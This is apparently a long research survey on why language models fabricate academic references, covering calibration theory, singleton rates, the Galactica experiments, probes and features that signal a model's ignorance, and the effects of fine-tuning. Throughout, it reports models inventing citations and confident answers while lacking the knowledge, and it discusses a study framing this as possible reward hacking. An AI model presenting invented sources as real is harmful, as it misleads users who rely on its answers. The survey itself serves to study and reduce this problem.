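Users can add to the pressure by making more detailed requests. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. They checked the references automatically against three indexes. The systems produced more invalid or inconsistent references when citation requirements were stricter. Without such requirements, they more often made unsupported claims about concepts. The study averaged only nine documents per system, which is too few to conclude much about any one system.

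The toy example suggests why strict requests might cause trouble. Suppose a model has memorized 30 of the 200 real works, spread evenly over the ten years. If a user asks for five references without specifying a year, the model can give five real ones. If the user asks for five from a particular year, the model has memorized only three, so it must either give fewer than five or produce at least two that it has not memorized, though it can still easily put the right year in all five.

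The much larger study by Zhao and colleagues, with 17,443 references on 144 questions, fits this account. When they restricted the publication years, they could confirm only 11.9% of Claude Sonnet's references, down from 38.1%, and 1.9% of GPT-4o's, down from 23.5%. Every permitted span ended in 2025, which also pushed the models towards recent work, so strictness alone doesn't explain the fall. When they combined the restriction with two other demands, they could confirm fewer than 1% of the references from three of the four models. The models still returned between 7.4 and 8 references on average when asked for eight.

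A longer list of references can be more accurate than a shorter one. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a survey of several approaches with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, the confirmed share of Claude Sonnet's references rose to 47.5%. They suggest that Sonnet had enough real references to draw on. The same request cut the share for Qwen 2.5, a smaller model, from 9.0% to 2.0%. A broad request lets a model cite any well-known works it has learned, but this helps only if it has learned enough of them.

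The required format can also discourage a model from abstaining, as with the *GhostCite* prompt. In a separate test, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, in JSON and with no explanation. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), an earlier account of this test, describes the format as effectively ruling out the answer "I don't know", although the prompt did tell the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure. One invented article has no volume or page numbers, so the model may have followed this instruction for the numbers, but it still supplied four authors, a title and a real journal.

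### Galactica's citation markers

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's attempt to make a language model a tool for finding scientific papers. The researchers trained the model on 106 billion tokens, mostly from papers. They replaced each citation in the training text with the cited work's title and first author's surname, enclosed between two special markers. A user could write a sentence and add the opening marker, and the model would continue with a title. The markers indicated where a reference belonged, but training still rewarded the model only for predicting the next token.

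This worked better than search in some tests. Given the name of a machine learning method or dataset, the largest version of Galactica correctly identified the paper that introduced it 51.9% of the time, compared with 30.9% for the best of three search tools and 7.0% for the smallest version of Galactica. When the researchers gave the models passages from papers and asked for the next citation, the largest version was right 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool.

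Taylor and colleagues also tested whether a reference should consist of a title or an arbitrary code. They trained one mid-sized model on each type of reference and asked both models for the papers behind 1,705 methods. They counted hallucinated answers separately from incorrect ones, which were presumably real papers that did not match the method.

| Mentions of the paper in the data | Titles: correct (%) | Titles: hallucinated (%) | Codes: correct (%) | Codes: hallucinated (%) |
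|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 54.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 5–9 | 36.3 | 29.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| 25–49 | 53.4 | 8.7 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| 100–499 | 64.6 | 8.3 | 63.5 | 1.0 |
| 500 or more | 78.6 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 |

For papers mentioned only once, the model that used titles hallucinated more than half of its answers. The model that used codes hardly ever hallucinated, but 94.7% of its answers were incorrect. This is probably because a model can combine familiar words into a new title that suits the topic, while an arbitrary code has no meaningful parts to combine. Meaningful words also make titles easier to predict correctly, because the surrounding sentence gives clues to them. Taylor and colleagues chose titles for the final model because titles were more accurate.

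Both models had the same training objective, so the objective alone does not determine whether a model that lacks the answer invents a work or names the wrong one. The form of the reference also matters, and ordinary references, with their descriptive titles and lists of surnames, are more like Galactica's titles than its codes.

### Whether next-word prediction explains too much

The same training leads language models to produce both correct and fabricated references, so the common explanation that a model is only autocomplete doesn't show why it produces one rather than the other.

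Next-word prediction is a useful explanation when combined with how often the training text mentions each work. Together, they imply that models should get the conventional parts of a reference right for nearly any work, but get the details specific to a work right mainly when it is mentioned often. Galactica's results support the second prediction, as its accuracy with titles rose from 13.8% for papers with one mention to 78.6% for those with at least 500.

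Niimi found a similar pattern in the test of GPT-4.1. Of the model's 100 references, 15 were wholly correct, 68 described real papers with some errors and 17 described papers that did not exist. Among the real papers, the similarity between the reference and the true record had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. For papers with more than about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the records almost word for word.

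This evidence is weaker than Galactica's. Niimi could not inspect the training text, so he used citation counts as a substitute for the number of copies in it, and the model itself chose which papers to list. He also found that GPT-4.1 learned publication years less well than any other field, whereas years were among the most reliable fields in the biomedical audit by Topaz and colleagues. His prompt may partly explain this, because he asked for recent papers and gave 2023 as the year in the sample entry.

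The explanation predicts less well what a finished chatbot does when it has no suitable reference. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the biomedical prompts, while most of the other models in that audit never declined. Such models usually all start with next-word prediction, so a difference this large probably comes from later training. The explanation also doesn't give the number of errors to expect from a base model that fits its training text well. Researchers have derived a lower bound on that number by a separate argument.

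## Why a model that fits its training text well still makes errors

A model that learns its training text well can still write falsehoods, even if the text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved this for some kinds of fact in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They and two colleagues extended the proof in an OpenAI preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. The later version also covers questions from a user and the answer "I don't know".

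The result needs a proof because some models never make errors. OpenAI's examples are a model that always answers "I don't know" and one that only recites passages from an error-free training text. But both do badly in pretraining, which rewards giving high probability to new text from the same source as the training text. A model that matched the true frequencies of all text would also make no errors, but it would need an impossibly large amount of data. The proof covers models that fit a large but limited amount of text well.

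### The "is it valid?" test

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with the easier task of recognizing it. They divide a set of plausible texts into valid texts and errors. In the case of hallucination, an error is a plausible text that contains at least one falsehood.

The argument then uses a hypothetical test in which the test-taker labels each item as valid or as an error. Half of the items are valid texts, drawn with the same relative frequencies as in the training source. The other half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely.

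Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If there are E possible errors, the model labels a text as valid when its probability is above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. For any model, the following holds:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it labels wrongly. V is the number of valid texts. The calibration term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and the training source produce texts whose probability is above 1/E.

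V/E is usually small. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones.

How informative the bound is depends on which texts count as plausible. In the earlier example, 200 of the 120,000 well-formed references are real. A model that has narrowed the 120,000 down to 1,200, including all the real ones, and gives each of those the same probability fabricates 83% of its references.

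If all 120,000 references count as plausible, the model accepts every real reference and 1,000 of the 119,800 false ones, so it mislabels 0.4% of the test items. The bound then guarantees an error rate of at least 0.7%. If only the 1,200 remaining references count as plausible, each has a probability below the new threshold of 1/1,000. The model therefore rejects them all and mislabels half the items, and the bound rises to 80%. So a model can be excellent at rejecting random combinations of authors and titles and still fabricate most of its references.

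### Why the bound holds

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold of 1/E separately.

The model's mistakes above the threshold are errors that it labels as valid. Errors fill half the test and are equally likely, so each of the E errors makes up 1/(2E) of it. But the model writes each mislabeled error with a probability of more than 1/E, so these errors add at least twice as much to its error rate as to its misclassification rate.

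The model's mistakes below the threshold are valid texts that it labels as errors. Suppose 30% of the text from the training source falls below the threshold. That text makes up 15% of the test, and the model mislabels all of it. If δ is zero, 30% of what the model writes also falls below the threshold. Very little of that can be valid. There are only V valid texts, and the model writes each one below the threshold with a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E of what it writes. The rest of the 30% must be errors. If δ isn't zero, this share may be smaller, but by at most δ. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the bound.

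A well-fitted model has to produce unusual statements about as often as people do. If it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, many of those it produces will be false.

The loss used in pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose texts above the threshold make up 80% of the training source but only 70% of the model's output. One could multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. The average loss would change by:

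−0.8 × ln(s) + ln(0.3 + 0.7 × s)

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1, so making s slightly larger reduces the loss. The size of the slope always equals δ. If training has reached a point where no small adjustment reduces the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, δ must be zero.

Calibration here means that the model writes certain texts about as often as they occur in the training source, not that its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives every birthday it knows and answers "I don't know" for everyone else. Its confidence may match its accuracy perfectly, but its δ is large, because people who write about birthdays rarely say that they don't know them. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model with accurate confidence has to hallucinate.

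OpenAI stresses that the argument applies to any model fitted to the frequencies of text, not only to models that predict one word at a time. A different way of generating sentences would therefore not remove the problem.

### Facts that appear only once

Calculating the bound requires knowing how often a model would fail the test. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate this rate from the training data with a method devised by Alan Turing.

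Turing's method estimates the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be missing from the sample so far. An item removed at random from the sample is new to the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of items that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person mentioned nowhere else. The singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the text doesn't give.

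The proof relies on the fact that a birthday missing from the training text can't have influenced the model. One can therefore imagine choosing the date at random after training has finished. Whichever dates the model accepts or rejects for that person, it should mislabel half of the test items about them on average. Twice its misclassification rate is then at least roughly the chance of meeting a missing birthday, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%:

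error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions, and N is the number of training examples. The term with N allows for the chance that the training examples are unrepresentative.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. With one million examples, the allowance for sampling grows from 1.5 to 11.8 percentage points, and the bound drops to 7.7%.

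The lower bound on the error rate cannot be much higher. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a method that memorizes every birthday in the training text. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its δ is zero, and in the case with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

This method gets every singleton right because it has memorized them all. The proof uses singletons to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, and it does not require a model to get the singletons themselves wrong.

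The same method shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A model that learns to abstain as often as people do will still guess at questions they would have answered. To avoid errors, it has to abstain when it doesn't know the answer itself.

In the original version, Kalai and Vempala make the strong assumptions that each document contains at most one fact, that all the training text is true, and that the training text gives no clue about which of the remaining claims are more likely to be true. One of their examples is a post about what somebody had for lunch and where. If half of such posts described something mentioned only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it wrote about. They concede that real text might behave differently. For instance, models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case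 the bound would not apply.

References only loosely fit the assumption that facts follow no pattern. An author's name makes some topics and journals much more likely than others, whereas one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. These patterns help a model rule out some false references, but often not all of them.

### An experiment with film facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models hallucinate more when more facts appear only once. Their facts came from the film database IMDb, and each consisted of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which predict each entry from only the one before it, on samples of 10,000 facts. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some facts much more than others.

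The share of false facts in the models' output rose in a nearly straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted direction, but the singleton rate was a poor forecast of the hallucination rate, which was only half as high when every fact was a singleton. The bound allows this gap if δ is large enough, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. But Miao and Kearns looked only for the general pattern and did not check the inequality strictly, because they found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data.

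The number of different facts rose with the singleton rate. A sample of 10,000 singletons contains 10,000 different facts, whereas a sample of the same size with no singletons contains at most 5,000. The models may therefore have made more errors at higher singleton rates partly because they had more facts to learn. They also hallucinated less when they could look back more than one entry, so the error rate depends on the type of model as well as the data.

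Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two versions each of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons.

Miao and Kearns also tested an implication of the theorem, that making calibration worse might reduce hallucination. In one test with the smallest model, T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last stage of training. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, though with ordinary training it would have continued to improve slowly. Miao and Kearns think that the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so wrote them more often, in place of facts it had learned less well.

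The method is less promising for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination in both versions, while repeating them early reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often. A model trained this way on references might keep citing the same few papers.

This test was not fully independent. The journal version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. Miao and Kearns also thank both of them for discussions. The experiments used films and biographies rather than references.

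### Why references do not fit the argument

The singleton argument does not easily explain fabricated references, as Kalai and Vempala themselves point out. People publish papers so that others will find them. Even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Few papers should therefore be singletons, except perhaps those that came out just before the developer collected the training text.

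At least half of the 274,000 references in one audit of GPT-4o did not exist. If papers missing from the training text were the only cause, at least half of all mentions of papers in that text would have to be of papers mentioned only once. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o had much more training after pretraining, but a share that high is hard to believe.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, based on the singleton rate. A model can make many more errors than that, but something other than the singleton rate must then explain most of the fabricated references.

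Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are poor at storing bibliographies. A database of titles built from the same training text would be more reliable than the model. If so, the training text contains the information, but the model has not stored it in a form that separates real references from false ones.

The bound can express a limitation of this kind:

error rate ≥ 2 × opt − V/E − δ

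Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that a given type of model can reach with any parameter values and any threshold. If opt is high, more training data won't make a model of that type accurate.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model makes the same prediction for both. If the sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

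Modern language models don't have this weakness. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may explain errors in references. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but it also needs them for everything else it learns.

Limited capacity is a plausible cause, but Kalai and colleagues do not calculate opt for references, so the formula doesn't show that it is the cause. A network might be able to store a bibliography in principle but fail to do so because of how developers train it. That would raise the actual model's misclassification rate but not opt. Better training could fix a poor fit, whereas reducing a high opt would require a different type of model.

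### Evidence from how often papers are mentioned

Errors about papers that appear several times in the training text help separate the two explanations, because facts missing from that text can't explain them. If storage is the problem, these errors should be common, and should become rarer with more mentions and with larger models.

Meta's Galactica is the best available test, because its developers could count how often each paper was mentioned in their training data. The version that identified papers by title still invented some of its answers when the right paper had more than 100 mentions, although a database would have needed only one mention to return it.

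Larger versions of Galactica identified the right paper much more often. A larger model doesn't change the singleton rate of its training text, so the improvement must come from better storage or better use of what is stored. Taylor and colleagues also found that the larger versions cited papers in proportions closer to the true ones. A model can therefore meet the theorem's condition of matching the frequencies of text and still make fewer errors as it grows, as long as it can also store more of the facts.

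Niimi's test of GPT-4.1 supports the same conclusion, but less directly. The model came close to word-for-word accuracy only for very highly cited papers. But a paper with a few hundred citations must appear many times on the web, so the model was making errors about papers that are far from singletons.

Niimi took citation counts from Google Scholar because it also covers teaching materials, blogs and online discussions, so its counts better reflect a paper's presence on the web. But he could calculate the correlation between citations and accuracy only for papers that exist, since an invented paper has no citation count. The correlation therefore shows that models get the details of highly cited papers wrong less often, not that they invent fewer references in well-known areas. He also measured accuracy with a program that compares the meanings of short texts, which works reasonably for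 titles but may be too lenient with a wrong page number.

Together, these results favour poor storage as the main cause, at least for titles, but they don't rule out singletons as a cause of errors in other parts of a reference. Kalai and Vempala show that their bound applies separately to different types of fact, so titles and DOIs can be considered separately. A paper's title may appear on fifty web pages and its DOI on only one or two. The singleton rate would then be much higher for DOIs than for titles, and a model could get the title right and the DOI wrong for purely statistical reasons.

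The same may be true of the link between a paper and a particular finding. To give the correct source for a narrow claim, a model needs to know which paper reported it. That link may appear only in the paper itself, even if the paper's title appears in many places. To settle this, researchers would have to count how often each kind of detail appears in a real training corpus.

A training text can also have a low singleton rate when many of its papers are obscure, because the rate is a share of mentions, not of papers. Suppose a text mentions 50 papers once each and another 50 papers 20 times each. Half the papers are singletons, but they account for only 50 of 1,050 mentions, so the singleton rate is 4.8%. If users ask about all 100 papers equally often, half their questions will be about singletons. The proof assumes that users' questions follow the same proportions as the training text,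 and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they don't. This could help explain why models do so much worse at filling a gap in a specialist passage than at listing papers on a broad topic.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the conclusion that all language models must hallucinate, although the title of their paper seems to imply it. Others have argued for that conclusion, and OpenAI names several, including Xu et al. in a 2024 paper (not *GhostCite*). OpenAI also cites that paper as evidence that AI systems make errors on computationally hard problems.

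OpenAI replies that a model can abstain. A system that answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Abstaining also works for problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. For example, a model asked to decrypt a message without the key can say that it can't.

This reply refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It is less helpful if the system must be able to discuss any subject, since a fixed list of questions and answers can't do that. OpenAI cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and others and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on a related trade-off. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A model that cited only papers it had memorized thoroughly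 could avoid fabrication, but it would leave out most of the literature.

In the birthday example with 100 million training examples, the bound implies that a model with an error rate of zero has a δ of at least 18 percentage points. Such a model must abstain much more often than the people who wrote its training text. Pretraining discourages this because the loss falls as δ shrinks, so developers have to teach the model to abstain in some other way, usually through further training. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in their sense.

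The theorem doesn't make fabricated references inevitable, even for base models, if few papers appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala think changing pretraining alone may correct them. They also see a reason to let a model consult a database while it writes, even one that contains nothing beyond the training text. If poor storage is the main problem, this should make it much more likely that a cited work exists and that its details are right, though a list of titles can't show whether a paper supports the claim.

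Without a database, a model can avoid fabricating references only by abstaining when it has no real one to give. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after further training because of benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. But to abstain at the right times, a model must also distinguish the references it has memorized from those it is making up.

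## What models register about their own ignorance, and what fine-tuning does to it

OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Even someone who didn't know the right date could suspect the answers, because they changed with every attempt.

If a model carries a usable sign of its own ignorance when it invents a reference, ignorance alone doesn't explain the invention. The model could have abstained, but training didn't reward abstention enough. If it carries no such sign, rewarding abstention won't help much. Researchers have found several of these signs in language models, but all are imperfect, and fine-tuning can train a model not to use them.

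### Asking a model who wrote its own references

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used inconsistencies in a model's answers to detect invented titles. They asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 topics from a standard classification of computer science, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched the web for each exact title and counted it as hallucinated if they found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

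By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 invented between 66.2% and 76.7%.

The researchers questioned each model about the titles it had generated, without giving it outside sources. In the direct test, they asked ten times whether a title existed and scored it by the share of "yes" answers. In the indirect test, they asked in three separate sessions who had written it, and the model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. In one example, a model confirmed that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but credited it to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

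A common measure of such tests is the AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen real title higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With GPT-4, the AUC was 0.878 for the question about authors and 0.887 for the best of three direct questions. The question about authors worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Averaging the two kinds of test worked best for every model, but no test was effective for the smaller Llama models.

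Agrawal and colleagues also list the agreement scores for 60 of GPT-4's titles. Of the 30 titles the search did not find, 26 scored zero. Of the 30 it found, 19 had the highest possible score and only two scored zero.

The test fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and credited it all three times to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test also fails when a model has learned a title but not its authors. In a similar sample from ChatGPT, eight of the 30 real titles scored zero, so withholding every title whose authors ChatGPT couldn't name consistently would have left out many real ones.

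Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not entirely a training problem, because the same model can detect many of its own invented references when questioned differently. This conclusion is right but limited, because their tests need a finished title to ask about and so don't show that the model had the same information while writing the title.

GPT-4 may also have judged some titles by their style. Naser's program, which was given only the text of references, had about the same success rate. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different models and references. But a high AUC doesn't by itself show that a model is using what it has learned about a paper.

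### Confidence in an answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether four Anthropic models, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, could estimate their own chance of being right. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities when the prompt listed the options with letters.

For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic and short computer programs. The probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. The estimates also improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question, which let it compare answers somewhat as in the test with authors' names.

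Two of the results suggest that references are a harder case. The models needed to see the options because an open question has many equivalent answers, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", and the probability is spread over all of them. A user who asks for a source can't list every paper as an option. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" also made accuracy and calibration significantly worse, and "none" is the correct answer to a request for a source when no paper supports the claim.

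The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they could answer a question. This worked well for the kind of question used in training. Models trained on trivia could also partly predict which mathematics and programming problems they could solve, although their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those problems.

A model that predicts its own successes may only have learned which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions seem to reflect some information about the particular model.

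They also examined models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage that uses a reward model. These models at first seemed poorly calibrated, but on several tests a single adjustment, called the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated again. It changes the probability of each option as follows:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ Σ p^(1/T)

Here p is the old probability, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a model gives one option 90% and the other 10%. With a temperature of 2, these become 75% and 25%, so the gap narrows but the same option stays ahead.

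Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have distorted the scale of these models' confidence more than it destroyed the information behind it. But this evidence comes from tests with fixed answer options. Someone who asks a chatbot for a reference doesn't see the probability the model assigned to it, and adjusting the temperature to correct that probability doesn't make the chatbot write that it is unsure.

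### Features that respond to familiar names

Researchers can also look for signs of ignorance inside a model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Llama 3.1.

They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

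Some features did this for all four types of name, and the best ones were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma, one feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These features affect whether the model answers. In the smaller Gemma's chat version, the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature while asking 100 questions about unknown names, and the model declined nearly all of them. When they removed the feature's influence from the model, it declined far fewer. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature.

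The unknown-name feature also reduced the model's attention to the name, and the model uses that attention to retrieve facts. So the feature seems to affect both the decision to answer and the retrieval of facts.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat model. Base models rarely refuse, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Gemma 2's developers had deliberately included examples that encouraged refusals.

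These interventions were about twice the size of the model's ordinary activity at that point, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. The signal also had little influence on the models' answers about themselves. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, its answer still leaned towards "yes".

Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a related mechanism. Features that lead it to decline are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress those default features. Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

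This mechanism can cause a false citation when the model recognizes a name but hasn't learned the answer. When a user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper by other people. When the user asks for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku declines. Karpathy's name weakly activates some of the features for familiar names and known answers, and strongly suppressing those features makes Haiku decline to name a paper by him too.

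A famous author or a well-studied topic may therefore make a model more likely to answer without making it more likely to be right. If a request gives only a familiar topic, nothing unfamiliar appears until the model writes a title, and by then it has already started the list of references.

### Probes trained on references

A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested two probes on 4,587 citations from Tülu 3 8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. An automatic system had checked the citations against five databases, and against the web when those left doubt, and labelled about half as fabricated.

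Naboulsi trained one probe on 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge and science. Its AUC was 0.947 on similar statements it hadn't seen, but 0.434 on the citations, which is no better than guessing. Probes at other layers did no better than 0.528. The model's activity therefore seems to contain no general sign of falsehood that this kind of probe can detect in both statements and citations.

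Naboulsi trained the other probe on half of the citations and tested it on the rest, which came from different questions. Its AUC was 0.886. The probe might have learned to recognize difficult questions instead of fabricated citations, so Naboulsi compared it with a probe for difficulty, which reached only 0.522.

This control accounts for the difficulty of the question but not the style of the reference. The model's internal activity also reflects the wording of the text, so the probe may have detected some of the same differences as Naser's program. Naboulsi claims only that one can read a signal correlated with fabrication from the model's activity, not that the model knows a citation is fake.

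In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested each field of a reference separately. They trained probes on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect errors in authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs, then tested the probes on topics not used in training.

When a probe was tested on the citation field it was built for, its AUC ranged from 0.812 to 0.922. On a different field, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, so a probe for wrong authors was almost useless for detecting a wrong title. The signal for authors was strongest in the later middle layers, while the signal for years weakened after the first few layers.

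These results suggest that a model has several weaker internal signals of a false reference, each tied to a kind of detail, and that a single simple signal is unlikely. A developer who wanted to use these signals might need a separate detector for each field, and perhaps for each model.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the individual neurons involved. They measured how much each of about 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output and picked a small set linked to errors in each field. Amplifying these neurons increased errors. Suppressing them improved accuracy, but suppressing random neurons did not. If suppressing a few neurons is enough to make a model write a correct detail, the model must have had that detail stored, and some false references occur because the model fails to retrieve what it knows.

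### How example answers can teach a model to guess

In supervised fine-tuning, the writer of an example answer may look up and correctly cite a paper that the model never learned. Training on that example makes the model more likely to produce the reference. A few such examples may teach it a few papers, but thousands can teach it to produce a reference whether or not it has one stored.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 requests for the source of a finding. The model already knows the right paper for 600 of them, and an internal feature perfectly separates these from the 400 it doesn't know. The people writing the example answers find a source for 950 of the requests and write "I don't know" for the other 50, of which 30 happen to be in the model's known group and 20 in its unknown group.

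To minimize its loss, the model has to abstain at the rate at which "I don't know" appears in the examples, which is 5% for both the known group (30 of 600) and the unknown group (20 of 400). The feature therefore has no effect on whether the model abstains, even though it is perfectly accurate. If the developer instead changes the answer to "I don't know" for the 400 papers that the model hasn't learned, and gives the source for the other 600, the model learns to abstain whenever the feature indicates that a paper is unknown.

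A developer must find out what a model has learned before writing examples that match the gaps in its knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues did this by asking for several facts about each name, and Kadavath and colleagues by sampling many answers and counting how many were right. With references, a person or program has to look up every answer. The result may also be unclear, because a request for papers on a topic has many good answers and a model may give a real paper on one attempt and an invented one on the next.

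Examples that match what one model knows may not match what its successor knows, because the successor will have learned different papers. Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Models trained to predict which questions they could answer did slightly better on new kinds of question when the training labels reflected their own successes instead of another model's. The two models had roughly equal ability.

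The same mismatch can arise when developers fine-tune a small model on answers from a stronger one, a process called distillation. Chen and colleagues tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers. When they asked for 15 references at a time, the distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B got 0.4% of its references entirely right, compared with 2.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. For the 32B models, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the distillation favoured reasoning at the expense of memory. The comparison can't show whether the models also learned to assert things that only the stronger model had stored.

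Gekhman and others, whose work OpenAI cites, found that fine-tuning a model on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. This may be because the model first learns how to give the facts it already has, and only later begins to fit the ones it lacks.

### The same models before and after fine-tuning

To see what each stage of training does, Naboulsi compared four versions of each of three open models: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after training on preferences, and the final release. Each version answered 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medical research, with four different prompts. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The table shows the share of answers that contained at least one citation, real or false.

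| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | OLMo 2 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.3 | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.5 | 66.6 | 54.9 |
| Preference training | 79.8 | 84.1 | 76.1 |
| Final release | 80.3 | 84.2 | 76.3 |

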